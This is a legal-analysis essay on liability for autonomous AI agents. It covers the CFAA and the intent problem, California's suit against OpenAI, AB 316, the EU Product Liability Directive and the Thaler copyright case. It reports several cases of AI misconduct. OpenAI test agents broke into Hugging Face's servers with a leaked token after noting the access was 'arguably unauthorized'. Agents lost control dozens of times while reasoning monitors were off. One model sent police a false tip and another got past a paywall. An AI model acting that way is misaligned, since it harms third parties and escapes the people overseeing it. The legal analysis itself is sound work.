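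### Did anyone intend the break-in?

If an OpenAI employee had done what the agents did, it would have been a clear violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law that Amazon used against Perplexity. Its central offence applies to whoever "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". It is fairly easy to attribute the agents' access to OpenAI. The Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's shopping assistant as a tool of the user who instructed it. By the same reasoning, the July agents were tools of OpenAI, which instructed them and also ran them on its own machines. The tool description helped Perplexity, but here it would count against the AI company. However, it does not establish that OpenAI intended the access, which the offence requires.

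Hutchins told Straight Arrow that the difficulty is the law's requirement that a person "knowingly hack a website". The federal statute is stricter, because in 1986 Congress changed the word in the central offence from "knowingly" to "intentionally". The Senate committee explained that the aim was to cover deliberate intrusions, not "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" ones. A victim who sues for damages under this offence has to prove the same intention. The Act also expressly bars civil suits under it for negligent software design.

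Earlier software has also gone further than its author wanted. In 1988 Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. It spread faster than he expected and crashed machines across the United States. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. It held that a conviction required intent to gain unauthorized access but not intent to cause damage, and Morris had designed the program to enter computers he had no right to use. OpenAI also told its agents to break into software, but it had supplied the targets for that purpose. Nobody at the company seems to have wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers.

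The simplest conclusion is that nobody intended the break-in, so there was no crime under this provision. That reading fits the words of the Act best, and American courts are supposed to resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. But the conclusion depends on what OpenAI's staff knew. If an employee had watched the agents enter Hugging Face on 11 July and let the test continue, that person would have trouble denying that they intended the access from then on. OpenAI says it did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face incident until 20 July. What the team saw in late May matters little here, because reaching the internet is not the same as entering somebody else's computer.

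This conclusion also means that a company that watches its agents closely may learn enough to be guilty, while one that doesn't look stays innocent. The doctrine of wilful blindness remedies this problem only in part. It treats people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Carelessly leaving a monitor switched off would not qualify, and a rule about knowledge probably could not satisfy a statute that requires intention.

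A court could also find the intention in the agents. One of them wrote in its reasoning, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." It called this "arguably unauthorized" and then continued. Such notes from a human hacker would nearly settle whether the hacker acted intentionally. Courts already attribute employees' criminal intentions to their companies. Under federal law, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the employee disobeyed the company's instructions.

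According to OpenAI, some of the agents refused to take part, and one called the others' conduct "clearly unethical". Such disagreement among employees would not protect a company, because one guilty employee is enough to make it liable. But that rule was made for employees, who are people. After the Perplexity ruling, an AI agent can't be the "whoever" in the statute, and it would be strange if it could still provide that person's state of mind. Some scholars want the law to attribute an AI system's purposes to a company anyway, but that would require changing the law.

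A prosecutor might instead argue that OpenAI's choice to lower the safeguards was enough to show intent. That argument has the advantage of resting on a decision that people made and that OpenAI itself called intentional. However, the Act requires the access to be intentional, and the decision was about safeguards.

Suppose Varnholt's engineers remove every limit from their refrigeration agent to see how far it can cut the electricity bill, and the agent breaks into the control system of the warehouse next door. The engineers meant to remove the limits but not to enter the neighbour's system. If they knew there was a serious risk that the agent would break in and went ahead anyway, they were reckless. Recklessness is enough for many crimes, but the intrusion offence under the Act requires intent. The Act also punishes reckless damage, but only where the intrusion that caused it was intentional.

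The Act probably does not cover the break-in, based on the facts OpenAI has published. Congress could close the gap by making it a crime to run dangerous agents recklessly. It would have to define the crime carefully, because developers also test models for hacking ability to find out what safeguards they need.

### Why negligence is easier to prove

A negligence claim avoids the problem because it depends on whether OpenAI was careless, not on what anybody intended. The agents' reasoning would matter only as evidence of how the loss happened.

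The choice to lower safeguards looks different in such a claim, because OpenAI left off two kinds of protection. It had a respectable reason to reduce refusals and similar restrictions, since a model that declines to attack anything can't show how well it attacks. But monitoring software, which reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person, does not stop the agent from attacking as well as it can. OpenAI already owned such software and used it elsewhere. Under the Learned Hand formula, the burden of also running it on these tests looks small beside the harm it might have prevented.

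OpenAI could reply that the version of its monitoring system available in early July might have missed the signs. Its estimate that monitoring would have raised the alarm in time is for the system it had in August, and it had improved the monitors with hindsight for that retrospective analysis.

Hugging Face would also face a legal obstacle, because California courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial losses, and the cost of investigating and repairing a computer break-in may well count as purely financial. Claimants whose losses were physical, like the forty diners, would not face this obstacle.

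### California's suit

State officials acted before any private claim of this kind could test these arguments. On 24 August Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), which states that OpenAI "unleashed" an experimental model, a verb that makes the company the actor. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

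The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on two laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Public nuisance law lets the state stop an interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

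Neither law generally requires proof that OpenAI meant to break into anything. Under the first, a practice is "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive the public, whatever the company intended. A practice is "unlawful" if it breaks another law, so the state could still have to prove intent if it relied on a computer crime statute, because California's covers people who act "knowingly". For public nuisance, the closest precedent is a 2017 appeals court decision that held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. Bonta likewise stresses knowledge, alleging that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous".

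#### Whether the attack was foreseeable

California Attorney General Rob Bonta says that press coverage and OpenAI's "self-serving statements" have evoked "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI, when the attack was "entirely foreseeable". This is a little unfair to OpenAI, which published its own mistakes along with its agents' more colourful messages. Bonta's case also relies on the agents' autonomy. His complaint describes agents that act autonomously and models that "do not behave predictably", because these traits make careless testing so dangerous.

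As with Varnholt's agent, whether the attack was foreseeable depends on how broadly the court describes the harm. Nobody could have predicted that agents would enter Hugging Face through those particular weaknesses, some of which nobody knew about at the time. OpenAI can also point out that it had tested its sandbox. But the broader risk was familiar. OpenAI notes that researchers have known for a decade that AI systems cheat on tasks when cheating scores better. It had trained very persistent agents, asked them to break into software and given them some tasks that none of its models had ever solved. One of its teams had seen unauthorised internet access six weeks before the attack. On that evidence the attack seems to have been foreseeable, though calling it "entirely" foreseeable is advocacy.

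Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. The losses of control were not necessarily break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. How much they help the state depends partly on when they happened. Incidents before July would show that OpenAI had been warned, and later ones would suggest that its repairs were not working.

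#### Promises of control

The allegation of deception bears most directly on how companies describe their systems. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models "under strict control and with constant oversight". In August the company said that its reasoning monitors had not run on the July tests. If the assurance covered those tests, the two statements contradict each other more strongly than any made by Air Canada, Workday or xAI. The state doesn't need estoppel to use the contradiction, because misleading the public about the company's control over its models would itself be the violation under the Unfair Competition Law.

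The two sides also differ on how OpenAI found out. The company has said since July that its own security team detected the activity. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The two accounts can't both be right as they stand. If OpenAI gave investigators a different account from the one it gave the public, that would matter well beyond the question of who noticed first.

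Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this alleged stonewalling as a main part of the case. OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what happened and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Pusateri also said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

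That last point is the closest OpenAI has come to a defence so far, and it is different from the autonomy defence. It may not help much. In a 1932 case about tugboats that went to sea without working radios, Learned Hand, the judge behind the negligence formula, held that a whole industry can be slower to take precautions than the law requires. If every major lab has identified the problem, each will also find it harder to argue that the next incident was unforeseeable.

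#### What the state wants

California is asking for court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, along with restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them. California courts have sometimes counted each person a company misled as a separate violation, which could make the total far larger because OpenAI has so many users. The orders may matter more than the money, because they could put a judge in charge of how OpenAI tests its models.

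The state is suing under two laws, named on the complaint's first page, and neither is AB 316, California's statute against the autonomy defence. AB 316 removes a defence and does not by itself give anyone a claim, so it would matter only if OpenAI told the court that the agents had acted by themselves. OpenAI does not appear to have answered the complaint in court yet. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026), the latest report on the case, says that Bonta repeated in a newsletter of 22 November that the company had "disregarded red flags".

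### Other suits, and the incidents at Anthropic

Private groups have sued too. One public-interest law nonprofit argues that OpenAI knew hundreds of "rogue" agents were "running amok", according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Here the plaintiff is the one who calls the agents rogue, and the word helps its case because a company ought to stop agents it knows are out of control.

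On 12 November four other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies together. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes a guide in which OpenAI tells businesses that agents can "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". OpenAI thus describes the same product as both independent and acting for someone. In July the agents were working on OpenAI's behalf, so the company could hardly argue that they were unconnected to it because they acted independently.

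The same complaint attributes two much smaller incidents to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. In one, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. In the other, Claude got past a paywall to reach the state of Georgia's vote-count data. The plaintiffs list both among the acts of agents "acting without human control", which is their own description. The news reports they cite for the Philadelphia incident rely on officials.

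The complaint quotes the documents for Anthropic's share sale, in which the company warned investors about "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident" and said that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover it. Because the warning is not about a particular model's behavior, Anthropic could still claim without contradicting it that nobody at the company expected the Philadelphia tip. But the company would find it harder to argue that it had never imagined serious harm from its models.

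The intent problem also arises outside computer crime, as in the Philadelphia incident. Laws against false police reports generally apply to people who know their report is untrue. If a model made up the tip and sent it without telling anyone, there may be no person who knew it was false.

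## Laws that remove the defence: California's AB 316 and Europe's product liability directive

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which takes effect on 9 December 2026, does not mention that defence but makes it much less useful, because manufacturers must pay for injuries that defective software causes even if nobody was careless.

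### What AB 316 forbids

AB 316 added section 1714.46 to California's Civil Code. Under this section, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The bill that Assemblywoman Maggy Krell introduced in January 2025 covered only defendants who "developed or used" AI, according to LegiPlex. The word "modified" was added later and brings in companies that adapt someone else's model. The law firm Baker Botts says the final wording covers the whole supply chain, from the developer of the underlying model to the business that uses the finished product. The section therefore applies to a warehouse operator that uses Varnholt's agent, even if the operator knows little about how the agent works. It does not clearly cover a shop that only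 resells AI software.

The definition of AI is broad, covering any machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and can infer from its input how to produce outputs that affect physical or virtual surroundings. Varnholt's agent qualifies because it inferred from the price of electricity what to do with the compressors, but a timer that cuts the power at two every morning does not, because it infers nothing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives examples that range from search engines to the most advanced models. Since the definition sets no minimum level of autonomy, a company cannot avoid the section by calling its system a mere tool.

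The ban has two parts. Autonomy "shall not be a defense", so it would not excuse Varnholt even if the agent really did choose to switch off the compressors. The defendant also "may not assert" it, so Varnholt's lawyers cannot make the argument to a jury that might be persuaded by it.

The argument would mostly have been about causation. Suppose a mechanic fits a car's brakes badly, and a stranger then cuts the brake line on purpose. A court may treat the stranger's act as an independent cause that breaks the link between the bad repair and the crash. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) explains that a company could try to cast its AI system as the stranger, and that no statute had ruled out this argument, which AB 316 now bars.

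The last part of the section allows a defendant to present "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and other evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". An affirmative defence is a reason why the defendant should not be liable even if everything the plaintiff alleges is true. One example is assumption of risk, the argument that the victim knowingly accepted the danger. *Risks Not Assumed* (Chamberlain, 2026) opposes applying this defence to harm from AI, but AB 316 leaves it available.

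The drafting is a little loose, because the plaintiff in a negligence case has to prove causation and foreseeability, so they are not affirmative defences. But it is clear enough that Varnholt may still argue that bad fish from another supplier made the diners ill, that nobody could have expected this kind of harm, or that the warehouse was to blame.

### Supporters, opponents and the September amendments

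The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego and the Organization for Social Media Safety sponsored AB 316. Both had watched courts take decades to settle who is liable for harm from online platforms and did not want the same delay with AI. The institute's letter to the governor, *Request for Signature* (2025), compares an AI system to a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner cannot shift the blame to the dog. The comparison is apt because a dog does act by itself, yet its owner can still be liable. But it also makes the bill seem stricter than it is, since California makes owners pay for most dog bites even when they were not negligent, and AB 316 creates no such liability for AI.

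The legislature had very little evidence that companies were using the defence. The Assembly committee called it a "theoretical defense" that did not appear to have been used in California and would probably fail. The main example in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is Air Canada. The committee quotes a news report in which the airline "said the chatbot was" a separate legal entity, but that was the tribunal's reading of Air Canada's argument. The sponsors' letter adds the example of Glimpse AI, whose companion chatbot had urged a researcher posing as a child to commit suicide. When the researcher complained, the company declined to act and described moderation as "censorship" of its "AI's language and thoughts". Glimpse was using the autonomy description to defend a moderation policy, not to answer a lawsuit.

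The California Legislature described the bill as "largely preemptive". There is a decent case for acting early. If the defence was bound to fail, barring it took nothing from companies and spared victims the expense of defeating it. The sponsors expected fewer motions and appeals, and earlier settlements. The Senate Appropriations Committee expected plaintiffs with better prospects to bring more cases, at about $10,500 in staff costs for each day in court. Both could be right, since there could be more cases but less argument in each.

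Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected that California should have worked out when plaintiffs can sue over AI before deciding what defendants may say in response. TechNet, an association of technology executives, thought the bill risked making companies strictly liable for any harm associated with AI by removing "key arguments regarding foreseeability, design diligence, and user error". The Assembly committee replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability, and that the opponents had never explained what good would come of letting a company blame its own software.

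By June, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had found a better objection. They accepted the bill's aim but reasonably feared that courts would read it as excluding "any evidence related to an AI or automated system". If Varnholt "may not assert" that the agent acted autonomously, a strict judge might stop its engineers from explaining what the agent did that night, even if the explanation showed that the compressors had failed for another reason. The Senate Judiciary Committee answered that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims and defendants could still offer evidence in reply.

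On 2 September 2025 the Senate added that answer to the bill, as the list of arguments a defendant may still make. The sponsors told the governor that these amendments had removed the opposition. The Senate Rules Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), dated 3 September, still lists TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce as opponents, but the committee had checked their positions on the day of the amendments, which may have been too early to record a change of mind. The Senate then passed the bill 38 to 0 and the Assembly 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). The governor signed it on 13 October.

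### What a company can still argue

AB 316 removes a defence but creates no new right to sue. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, regretted that it did not make a victim's case easier to prove. The California Legislature gives the example of an invented company, XYZ Corp., that makes navigation software for self-driving cars. To save money, XYZ skips recommended safety checks and never properly tests how the software handles construction zones. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping and badly injures a pedestrian. Under AB 316, XYZ cannot blame the software's "decision" to accelerate, but the pedestrian still has to show that the design or the testing was flawed. If XYZ had tested the software as thoroughly as any reasonable company would, the pedestrian's negligence claim would fail.

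The section also blocks only the defence that the AI acted autonomously. A company can still call its system autonomous to claim a right, as Thaler did with his AI system's image. It can also call the system a tool and blame the person who used it, as xAI does. The September amendments expressly let the company present evidence of that person's fault. A company in a Californian court now has a legal reason to call its system a tool.

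Claims that depend on intent are another difficulty. The Assembly committee asked how fraud, defamation or discrimination would apply when an AI system causes the harm, and left the question open. A company that answers a fraud claim by saying nobody there meant to deceive anyone is denying something the plaintiff must prove, not using the barred defence.

The largest gap in AB 316 is foreseeability. Varnholt can no longer argue that the agent acted by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. Its engineers may explain at length how the agent learns, why its choices surprise even them, and how many tests it passed. A jury could hear almost the same testimony as before AB 316 and reach the same verdict for a different stated reason.

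The legislature's documents are confusing here. The Assembly Judiciary Committee wrote in the spring of 2025 that defendants might argue that an AI system "acted unforeseeably", and that the bill sought to prevent this argument. The September analysis repeats the sentence, although by then the bill expressly allowed evidence of foreseeability. A court would probably follow the text of the statute over a comment written for an earlier version. It could also try to give effect to both by admitting evidence of the agent's unpredictability on whether Varnholt took reasonable care, then instructing the jury that the agent's choice can't by itself break the chain of causation between Varnholt's carelessness and the harm.

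The sponsors reply that this is how it should be. Their letter asks for AI companies to be "equally responsible or not responsible" for harm as the makers of every other machine, and the maker of a lawnmower can also argue that an accident was unforeseeable. This is fair. But lawnmowers rarely do things their makers didn't foresee, while the makers of AI agents often sell them precisely because nobody has to specify each step, so the argument may help those makers quite often.

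How often a harm counts as foreseeable will depend on how broadly judges and juries describe it. The sponsors' phrase "intended autonomy" helps plaintiffs argue for a broad description, because a company that deliberately built a system to find its own methods can hardly claim that it couldn't foresee the system finding one. Baker Botts advises companies to prepare for this argument by keeping records of their tests, their monitoring and all model updates. Plaintiffs could also use those records to learn which risks the company had considered.

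No court appears to have applied AB 316 in its first eleven months. This may be partly because California's Civil Code is not retroactive unless it expressly says so, and lawsuits over harm in 2026 have barely begun. Lansing (2026) notes in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* that California's suit against OpenAI rests on other laws.

### Dividing a $1 million loss

This example moves Varnholt's warehouse to California and adds a user as a third party. Varnholt is the developer and the warehouse company is the deployer. The user is a fish dealer who rents a cold room there and set the agent to save as much electricity as possible. The warehouse's night manager ignored a temperature alarm, and the dealer sold the fish without checking it. The forty diners' losses are $600,000 in medical bills and lost wages and $400,000 for pain and suffering, or $1 million in all.

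California treats those two sums differently. For economic losses, such as medical bills, the diners can collect the full amount from any defendant who is partly at fault, and the defendants then settle up among themselves. For pain and suffering, each defendant pays only its own share. (The legislature's analysis of AB 316 states that a victim's recovery shrinks with any fault of other parties. That is too broad, because it is true only of the second kind of loss.)

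Before AB 316, all three defendants could have argued that the agent's decision was an independent cause. If a court had fully accepted that argument, they would have owed nothing.

A jury might instead have treated the agent as a fourth wrongdoer, assigning 50 per cent of the blame to the agent, 25 to Varnholt, 15 to the warehouse and 10 to the dealer. The diners would still have collected all $600,000 of their economic losses, with the three defendants paying $300,000, $180,000 and $120,000 in proportion to their blame. But each defendant would have owed only its own percentage of the $400,000 for pain and suffering, which comes to $100,000, $60,000 and $40,000. The diners would have been left $200,000 short, because the agent has no money to pay its half.

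Under AB 316, the agent no longer gets a share of the blame, because it is not a "person or entity" whose fault the jury can compare with the others'. The same relative blame becomes 50 per cent for Varnholt, 30 for the warehouse and 20 for the dealer, and the diners recover everything. Varnholt can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. If it succeeds, the warehouse and the dealer split the loss 60 to 40, because their mistakes did not depend on predicting what the agent would do. If the jury finds that nobody was careless, the diners' negligence claim fails, as it would have if the autonomy defence had succeeded.

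| | Varnholt pays | Warehouse pays | Fish dealer pays | Diners go without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before: agent's choice is an independent cause** | $0 | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| **Before: agent gets half the blame** | $400,000 | $240,000 | $160,000 | $200,000 |
| **After: three defendants share the blame** | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| **After: Varnholt could not have foreseen the harm** | $0 | $600,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
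| **After: nobody was careless** | $0 | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

The outcomes in the first two rows were never likely. Software has no legal duties, so a Californian judge would probably have refused to let a jury blame it even before 2026. In practice, AB 316 makes that refusal certain and saves the diners the cost of arguing for it. The outcomes in the last two rows are much more realistic, and AB 316 leaves both possible.

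The table also assumes that everyone can pay. If the fish dealer in the third row went bankrupt, the diners could collect its $120,000 share of the economic losses from the other two, but they would lose its $80,000 share of the damages for pain and suffering.

### Europe's rule: defective software and a manufacturer in control

EU member states must change their own laws by a deadline to implement Directive 2024/2853, which replaces product liability rules from 1985. The old rules did not make clear whether software was a product. Under the new directive, software is a product, including AI systems, whether it runs on a customer's machine or on the supplier's servers. The main exception is free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

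Suppose Varnholt starts selling its agent in Europe in 2027, and the compressors in a Rotterdam warehouse shut off. As under American strict product liability, the diners would have to prove that a defect in the agent harmed them, but not that Varnholt was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and most people expect refrigeration software to keep food cold.

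The directive lists circumstances that a court must consider in judging a product's safety, including the effect of its ability to go on learning after the manufacturer has sold it. The introductory notes add that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This nearly reverses the autonomy defence, because Varnholt's statement that its agent does unexpected things would come close to describing a defect in it.

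#### How long the manufacturer stays liable

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. That defence makes more sense for a kettle, which the manufacturer no longer controls after selling it, than for an agent that Varnholt updates every fortnight.

The new directive takes this defence away where software, an update or a missing safety update made the product defective while it was still within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, itself or through somebody else, and it also controls any changes or added components that it makes or approves. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, stresses that failing to issue a security update can be enough to make a small software business liable.

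Control here means the power to change the software, not the ability to predict what it will do next. Varnholt could have sent out a temperature limit the week before, so the agent was in its control. This definition avoids much of the argument over whether an AI system is a tool or an independent actor, because companies know whether they can update their products and usually advertise it when they can.

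A drawback of the rule is that a company reduces its liability for later defects by giving up its power to update a product, even though software often needs updates to stay safe. A business that substantially modifies somebody else's software outside the original manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer itself.

#### Evidence and presumptions

The diners may not know why the agent acted as it did. Once they show that their claim is plausible, a court can order Varnholt to disclose relevant evidence, such as its logs and test results, with protection for trade secrets. This is a considerable change in much of Europe, though parties to American lawsuits routinely demand each other's documents.

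The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- Varnholt fails to disclose the evidence.
- The agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

Another presumption applies if the diners still face excessive difficulty in proving a defect or its link to their illness, especially because the technology is so complex. They then need only show that the defect or the link is likely, and the court must presume it. Varnholt can rebut any of these presumptions, but it has to produce the evidence.

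A manufacturer can still use a form of the "we could not have known" defence. It generally escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect while the product was in its control. The test is based on the most advanced knowledge available, so Varnholt would not escape liability just because its own engineers did not know of the defect. Researchers have known for years that AI systems find unwanted ways to reach their goals, so the makers of AI agents will find this defence hard to prove.

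Varnholt also cannot reduce what it owes the diners by pointing to the alarm the warehouse ignored, because under the directive someone else's contribution to the harm doesn't lower the manufacturer's liability to the victim. Varnholt would have to pay in full, including for pain and suffering where national law compensates it, and then try to recover part of that from the warehouse. Its user terms would not reduce what it owes the diners either, because a manufacturer cannot limit this liability to an injured person by contract.

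#### Losses outside the directive

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or the thawed fish, which was business property. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable for injuries under the directive, but not for lost money.

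Most of the disputes over Air Canada, Workday and OpenAI would therefore fall outside the directive even if they had arisen in Europe. Moffatt lost only money, and discrimination in hiring does not by itself count as damage. Hugging Face could not claim because it is a company, and only human beings can. OpenAI's agents were also still being tested, and the directive applies only to products that a manufacturer has put on the market or into service. St. Clair, however, might have a claim against xAI if the images caused her a recognised psychological illness.

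#### Timing and national laws

The new rules cover only products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An agent that Varnholt launched the previous spring would stay under the 1985 rules, at least until an update changed it so substantially that it counted as a new product.

Member states have the same deadline to pass their own laws, and Austria is almost certain to miss it. Januschewsky reports that consultation on the Austrian draft closed on 12 November, and that five days before the deadline the government had not yet put a bill before parliament. A directive cannot normally impose duties on a private company until national law does. In the meantime, Austrian courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could. If that was not enough, an injured person might have to claim against the Austrian state for missing the deadline.

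### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

Under the Product Liability Directive, the diners can sue Varnholt but usually not the warehouse, because the warehouse used the agent but did not make it, import it or sell it under its own name. To sue the warehouse, they would need an ordinary negligence claim under national law, where it is hard to link a company's mistake to an AI system's behaviour.

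In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive for claims of this kind. It would have applied to businesses that use AI as well as those that make it. Companies could have claimed under it, and it would have covered any loss for which national law allows damages, including discrimination and lost money in some countries.

The proposal would still have required claimants to prove fault, but it would have made causation easier to prove. Suppose the warehouse broke a legal duty to keep a person watching the agent. The diners would have had to prove that breach, show that it had probably influenced what the agent did, and prove that switching off the compressors made them ill. The court would then have presumed that the breach led to the agent's action unless the warehouse disproved it. For AI systems that EU law does not class as high-risk, the court would have applied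 the presumption only if the link was excessively difficult to prove. The proposal would also have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and presume that a company that refused had broken its duty unless it proved otherwise.

This presumption targeted almost the same argument as AB 316. A company that had broken a safety rule could no longer have defended itself by saying that no one could explain what happened inside the AI system between the violation and the injury. It could still have tried to prove that the violation made no difference.

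The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Critics had argued that the Product Liability Directive and the EU's AI Act already burdened companies enough. Incidents involving AI agents have since revived the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the many companies behind one AI product. The Parliament's centrist parties are divided over bringing the rules back, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. A Green member who wants them told colleagues, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." But the 1985 directive already covered phone chargers, and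 the new one will soon cover software that injures someone. Harms such as a rejected job application or an emptied bank account are harder cases for Europe.

### Forbidding an argument or making it matter less

Varnholt's chief engineer might truthfully tell a court, "We still can't explain why the agent did it." In California, AB 316 prevents Varnholt from using this as a defence in itself, but the statement may still help the company show that the harm was unforeseeable. In Europe, the same statement may instead help the diners, because it suggests that a defect would be excessively difficult for them to prove, which brings them closer to a presumption of defectiveness.

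The European method is much stronger than AB 316 for people injured by software. But under the European method, unlike AB 316, a manufacturer that did everything a reasonable company would do may still have to pay. TechNet's warning about strict liability was wrong about the Californian law, but it fairly describes the European one. The usual argument for strict liability is that a manufacturer can insure itself and spread the cost over all its customers, while forty people with food poisoning cannot. That argument is less convincing for a small software company whose insurer does not know how to price the risk.

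AB 316 is broader than the European directive. It applies to any civil claim over harm from AI, including claims by companies and claims for lost money, and it covers deployers as well as developers. If Moffatt had sued in California in 2026, AB 316 would have barred the argument that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada, while the European directive would not have helped him.

In Europe, how a company describes its product still matters, because a court must consider how the manufacturer presented it. When Varnholt tells customers to set a target and go home, it raises the level of safety that people are entitled to expect. Calling the agent "a tool" in the small print would do little to lower that level, since a warning does not make a defective product safe.

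Neither law depends on whether a company has described its system consistently. AB 316 would bar the autonomy defence even to a company that had always honestly called its agent autonomous. It would not stop a company from telling safety inspectors that its agent was unpredictable and then telling a jury that the agent only did what the user asked.

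## Holding a party to its earlier account: Stephen Thaler's image and the law of estoppel

Courts have rules much older than AB 316, mostly forms of estoppel, that can stop a party from changing its account of the facts. One of the clearest changes of account about an AI system came from Stephen Thaler, the inventor who named his system as the author of an image. The courts stopped him without using estoppel.

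### Thaler's two accounts of one picture

In May 2019 Thaler asked the US Copyright Office to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". On the form he named the "Creativity Machine", an AI system he had built, as the author and himself as the copyright owner. He described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". The Office refused because no human had created it.

Thaler twice asked the Office to reconsider, and each time he confirmed that the picture "was autonomously generated by an AI". He argued that requiring a human author was unconstitutional. He needed a picture without a human author to test that rule, so it made sense for him not to claim any part in making it. He also argued that the picture was a work made for hire, which would have given him the copyright, as an employer gets the copyright in an employee's work. The Office's Review Board issued its final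 refusal in February 2022. It relied on his statement that no person had contributed anything creative, and it noted that he had no contract with the Creativity Machine.

Thaler then sued, and his account changed. He told the court that he had "provided instructions and directed his AI to create the Work", that he entirely controlled the AI, and that it operated only at his direction. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2023), Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that these statements "directly contradict the administrative record". A court reviewing an agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act normally considers only the information the agency had. The Office had based its decision on Thaler having played no role in making the picture, and he had never corrected this. Howell held that it was too late for him to change the facts, and that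 a picture made without any human involvement had never had a copyright for anyone to own.

The conflict may be a little less stark than Howell thought. Thaler's statements about control come from the part of his brief about how the copyright had passed to him, and an employer controls employees who still do much of their work unsupervised. Varnholt similarly controls its refrigeration agent without choosing each of its actions. But Thaler also wrote that he had directed the AI to create this particular picture. His two accounts meet the test for real inconsistency because they concern the same system, the same picture and the same factual question of whether he helped make it.

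In March 2025 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Judge Patricia Millett explained that many parts of the Copyright Act make sense only if authors are human. An author owns the copyright from the moment of creation and so must be able to own property. The copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and certain rights pass to the author's widow or children. The Act treats machines as tools where it mentions them. Millett also cited a 1978 report in which a commission set up by Congress called the computer "an inert instrument" that does only what someone directs it to do. She used this description to show what Congress meant by "author" in 1976, though it fits today's AI agents poorly.

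The appeal judges did not consider Thaler's argument that he was himself the author because he had made and used the Creativity Machine. Howell had held that he waived this argument, meaning that he lost it by not making it to the Copyright Office. In his opening brief on appeal, he answered her with a single sentence saying that she had misunderstood the record. The D.C. Circuit held that this was not enough to preserve the argument. A party can waive an argument without contradicting itself, so Thaler would have lost this one even if both his accounts had been true.

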